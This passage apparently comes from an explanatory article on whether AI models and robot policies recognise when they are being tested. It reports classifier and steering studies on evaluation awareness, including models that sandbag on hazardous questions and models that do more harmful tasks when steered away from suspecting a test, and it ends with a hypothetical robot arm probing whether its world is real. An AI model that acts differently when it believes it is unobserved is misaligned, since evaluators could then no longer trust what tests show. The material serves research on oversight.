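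Nguyen and colleagues then ran the classifier on four existing sets of tests for deceptive behaviour. It labelled all the prompts in the insider trading set as tests, along with 94% in a set about deliberate underperformance and 81% in a set of role-playing scenarios. It labelled only 37% as tests in the fourth set, which had short and fairly realistic descriptions. They concluded that many safety tests probably already look artificial to the model.

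### Detecting a test or detecting a multiple-choice question

Benchmark questions tend to be multiple-choice questions with four options or tidy word problems, while real users ramble. A classifier that learned to recognise multiple-choice questions would therefore seem to recognise tests.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the effect of benchmark format from that of being a test. She had a language model rewrite users' ordinary chatbot requests in benchmark format, and she took lines of conversation from a test dataset as casual-looking test material. She then trained classifiers on a smaller Llama model in two ways. Standard training used only benchmark questions and ordinary requests, while paired training used all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted whether a prompt was a test.

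| Prompts | Labelled a test after standard training | Labelled a test after paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual lines from a test dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Users' requests as written | 0% | 0% |

After standard training, the classifier had learned almost nothing except the format. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had practically no effect.

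The success of paired training is less convincing. The classifier labelled new prompts correctly, but they came from the same four sources as its training examples. The casual test items are opening lines of dialogues, which seem to contain little that would reveal a test, so a perfect score on them suggests that the classifier may have learned to recognise the dataset. The experiment also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

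This objection applies less to Nguyen and colleagues' classifier, because the two prompts in each training pair had the same format. But the benchmarks and user requests they later checked it on did look different. They noticed that prompts labelled as tests were often more structured, and that the classifier mistook some maths questions from users for tests.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows which prompts a model has recognised as tests. To get round this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tested whether classifiers built on the original model could predict the sign from internal values before it appeared.

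The best classifier ranked a prompt that led to the sign above one that didn't 66% of the time, the median across four datasets. The best of the other methods reached 72%. A classifier built from matched pairs of prompts scored 93% on one dataset and close to chance on the other three. In that one dataset, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign 97% of the time.

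This result may slightly understate how well the classifiers work, because the extra training could have changed how the model represents a test. The sign is also only a trained stand-in for recognition. But the cues that triggered it were mostly obvious, such as multiple-choice options, and the classifiers still couldn't predict the sign reliably.

### What a reading of "simulated" shows

For a robot with a camera, the look of the scene can affect a classifier in the way format does. A classifier trained on recordings from a simulator and a warehouse may end up detecting white light, which may partly explain the perfect scores that Wei and colleagues got on the block-pushing task.

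She could use Devbunova's design and add recordings of the real arm under flat white light and of a simulated arm in a carefully rendered warehouse. If the classifier calls the real arm simulated whenever the light is white, she knows it has learned to detect the lighting. The classifier could still be useful, because the robot may also use the light to tell simulation from reality.

Even if a classifier could perfectly read from an arm's internal state whether it is in simulation, that wouldn't reveal why the arm pushed a box. A competent policy that has worked in both simulation and the real world may well encode which one it is in, whether or not it ever tests reality. Suppose the classifier correctly reads "simulated" for 99% of arms that only do their task and for 99% of arms that also test reality. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the engineer can infer from the reading that the arm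 has this information, but she has no evidence about whether it ran tests to get it.

If a reading shows that the robot is already sure whether its world is real, that may be slight evidence that a push is not a reality test, since the robot would have little to gain from one. An engineer might therefore look for readings that show uncertainty before a push and confidence afterwards, but an ordinary push can produce the same change.

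To detect the motive itself, a monitor would need a classifier trained on recordings of robot arms that pushed boxes to test reality and of arms that made the same pushes to weigh the boxes, all reliably labeled by motive. Engineers could in principle train an arm to make reality tests and label them, much as Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to add a sign. They would then have to show that the classifier also works on arms that picked up the habit some other way.

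### Changing what the arm believes about its world

An experiment can give better evidence of the arm's motive. The engineers keep the boxes, task instructions and starting positions the same, change only whether the arm believes its world is real or simulated, and count its exploratory actions. If the policy accepts written instructions, the simplest way to change this belief is to tell the arm which world it is in. The averages below are invented and show how many times an arm nudges its first box.

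| What the engineers tell the arm | Arm that only works | Arm that is gentler with real boxes | Arm that tests reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.85 |
| It is in a simulation | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| It is in the real world | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.70 |

A difference in nudging between the two labels isn't enough to show that an arm tests reality, because it might nudge real boxes less often simply because they can break. An arm that tests reality should stop making extra nudges once it knows from either label which world it is in.

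The effect could be small. If nudges vary as much as in the earlier example of a working arm and a testing arm, the engineers would need about 430 runs without a label and 430 with one to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 nudges, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Doing that many runs would be a lot of work on a real arm but not in simulation.

An arm without a label may also make extra nudges because it needs the friction value to do its job. The engineers can rule out this explanation by giving the arm the weight and friction of every box in all the runs.

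The arm also has to believe the label. An arm that ignored it would keep testing in every condition and look like one that was only doing its job. The label's wording matters too. On a set of multiple-choice questions, Donnelly and colleagues' model normally added its sign to 99.7% of answers. It did so for 98.3% when its instructions said it was in deployment, but for only 0.1% when they said this was not an evaluation. A model can be both in deployment and under evaluation, so the deployment statement didn't rule out a test. Similarly, telling a robot that its arm is real leaves open whether somebody is testing it.

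### Steering the internal values

If a policy doesn't take written instructions, or treats them as false, engineers could try to change whether the network represents its situation as a test or as deployment. Researchers have done this with language models by steering, which shifts the network's internal values along a direction like the one in the classifier recipe.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, steered three reasoning models by editing their weights. Without steering, one of them, QwQ-32B, raised the possibility of a test in 17.7% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. Steering it towards awareness of a test increased that to 57.9%, and steering it away reduced it to 0.8%. Steering also changed how often the models went ahead when asked to use a tool for a harmful task, such as forging a transcript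 from a named university. QwQ-32B went ahead with 36.2% of these tasks without steering, 56.3% when steered towards awareness of a test, and 28.8% when steered away from it.

Qwen3-32B reacted differently. It carried out 20.1% of the tasks without steering, 22.2% when the researchers steered it towards awareness of being tested, and 41.8% when they steered it away. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that the model had been carrying out fewer tasks because it suspected a test. The same intervention can therefore make one model more likely to do harm and another less likely, so engineers can't assume that a result from one robot policy applies to the next.

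Steering can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its label. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to underperform on questions about hazardous subjects, which cut its score from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the classifier's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with some other internal features recovered up to 25%, but one that recovered about 22% was related to Japanese emoticons. Engineers who steer a robot towards "real" and see fewer pushes should therefore repeat the experiment with unrelated directions of the same strength, to check whether any disturbance would have had that effect.

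A plain sentence in the prompt often works better. In the same experiment, adding one recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. On a set of harmful requests, Donnelly and colleagues' model added its sign to 5% of answers normally, 41% when they steered it towards evaluation and 94% when they told it that it was being evaluated.

A direction that poorly predicts a model's behavior might still be useful for changing that behavior. Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's classifier score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. The correlation never rose above 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Yet steering four models along the classifier's direction clearly increased mentions of tests in three of them, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a three-point scale at their most responsive layers.

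Researchers have already used interpretability tools on robot policies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered the internal values of two policies as they ran, changing the behaviour of one in simulation and the other on a physical arm. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run into another and see how the action changes. Neither paper is about whether the robot's world is simulated, and using these methods to find out why a robot explores is still only a proposal.

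If it works, engineers might be able to apply it to a particular push. Suppose a warehouse arm nudged a box, and the log contains everything the policy had received up to that moment, its internal memory, and the random numbers it used. The engineers could feed all of this back into the policy on a computer, change only the label, and see whether it still commands the nudge. They could do this thousands of times without running the arm. But they could trust the comparison only as far as the first command that differed, because the log doesn't show what the arm would have felt after a different command.
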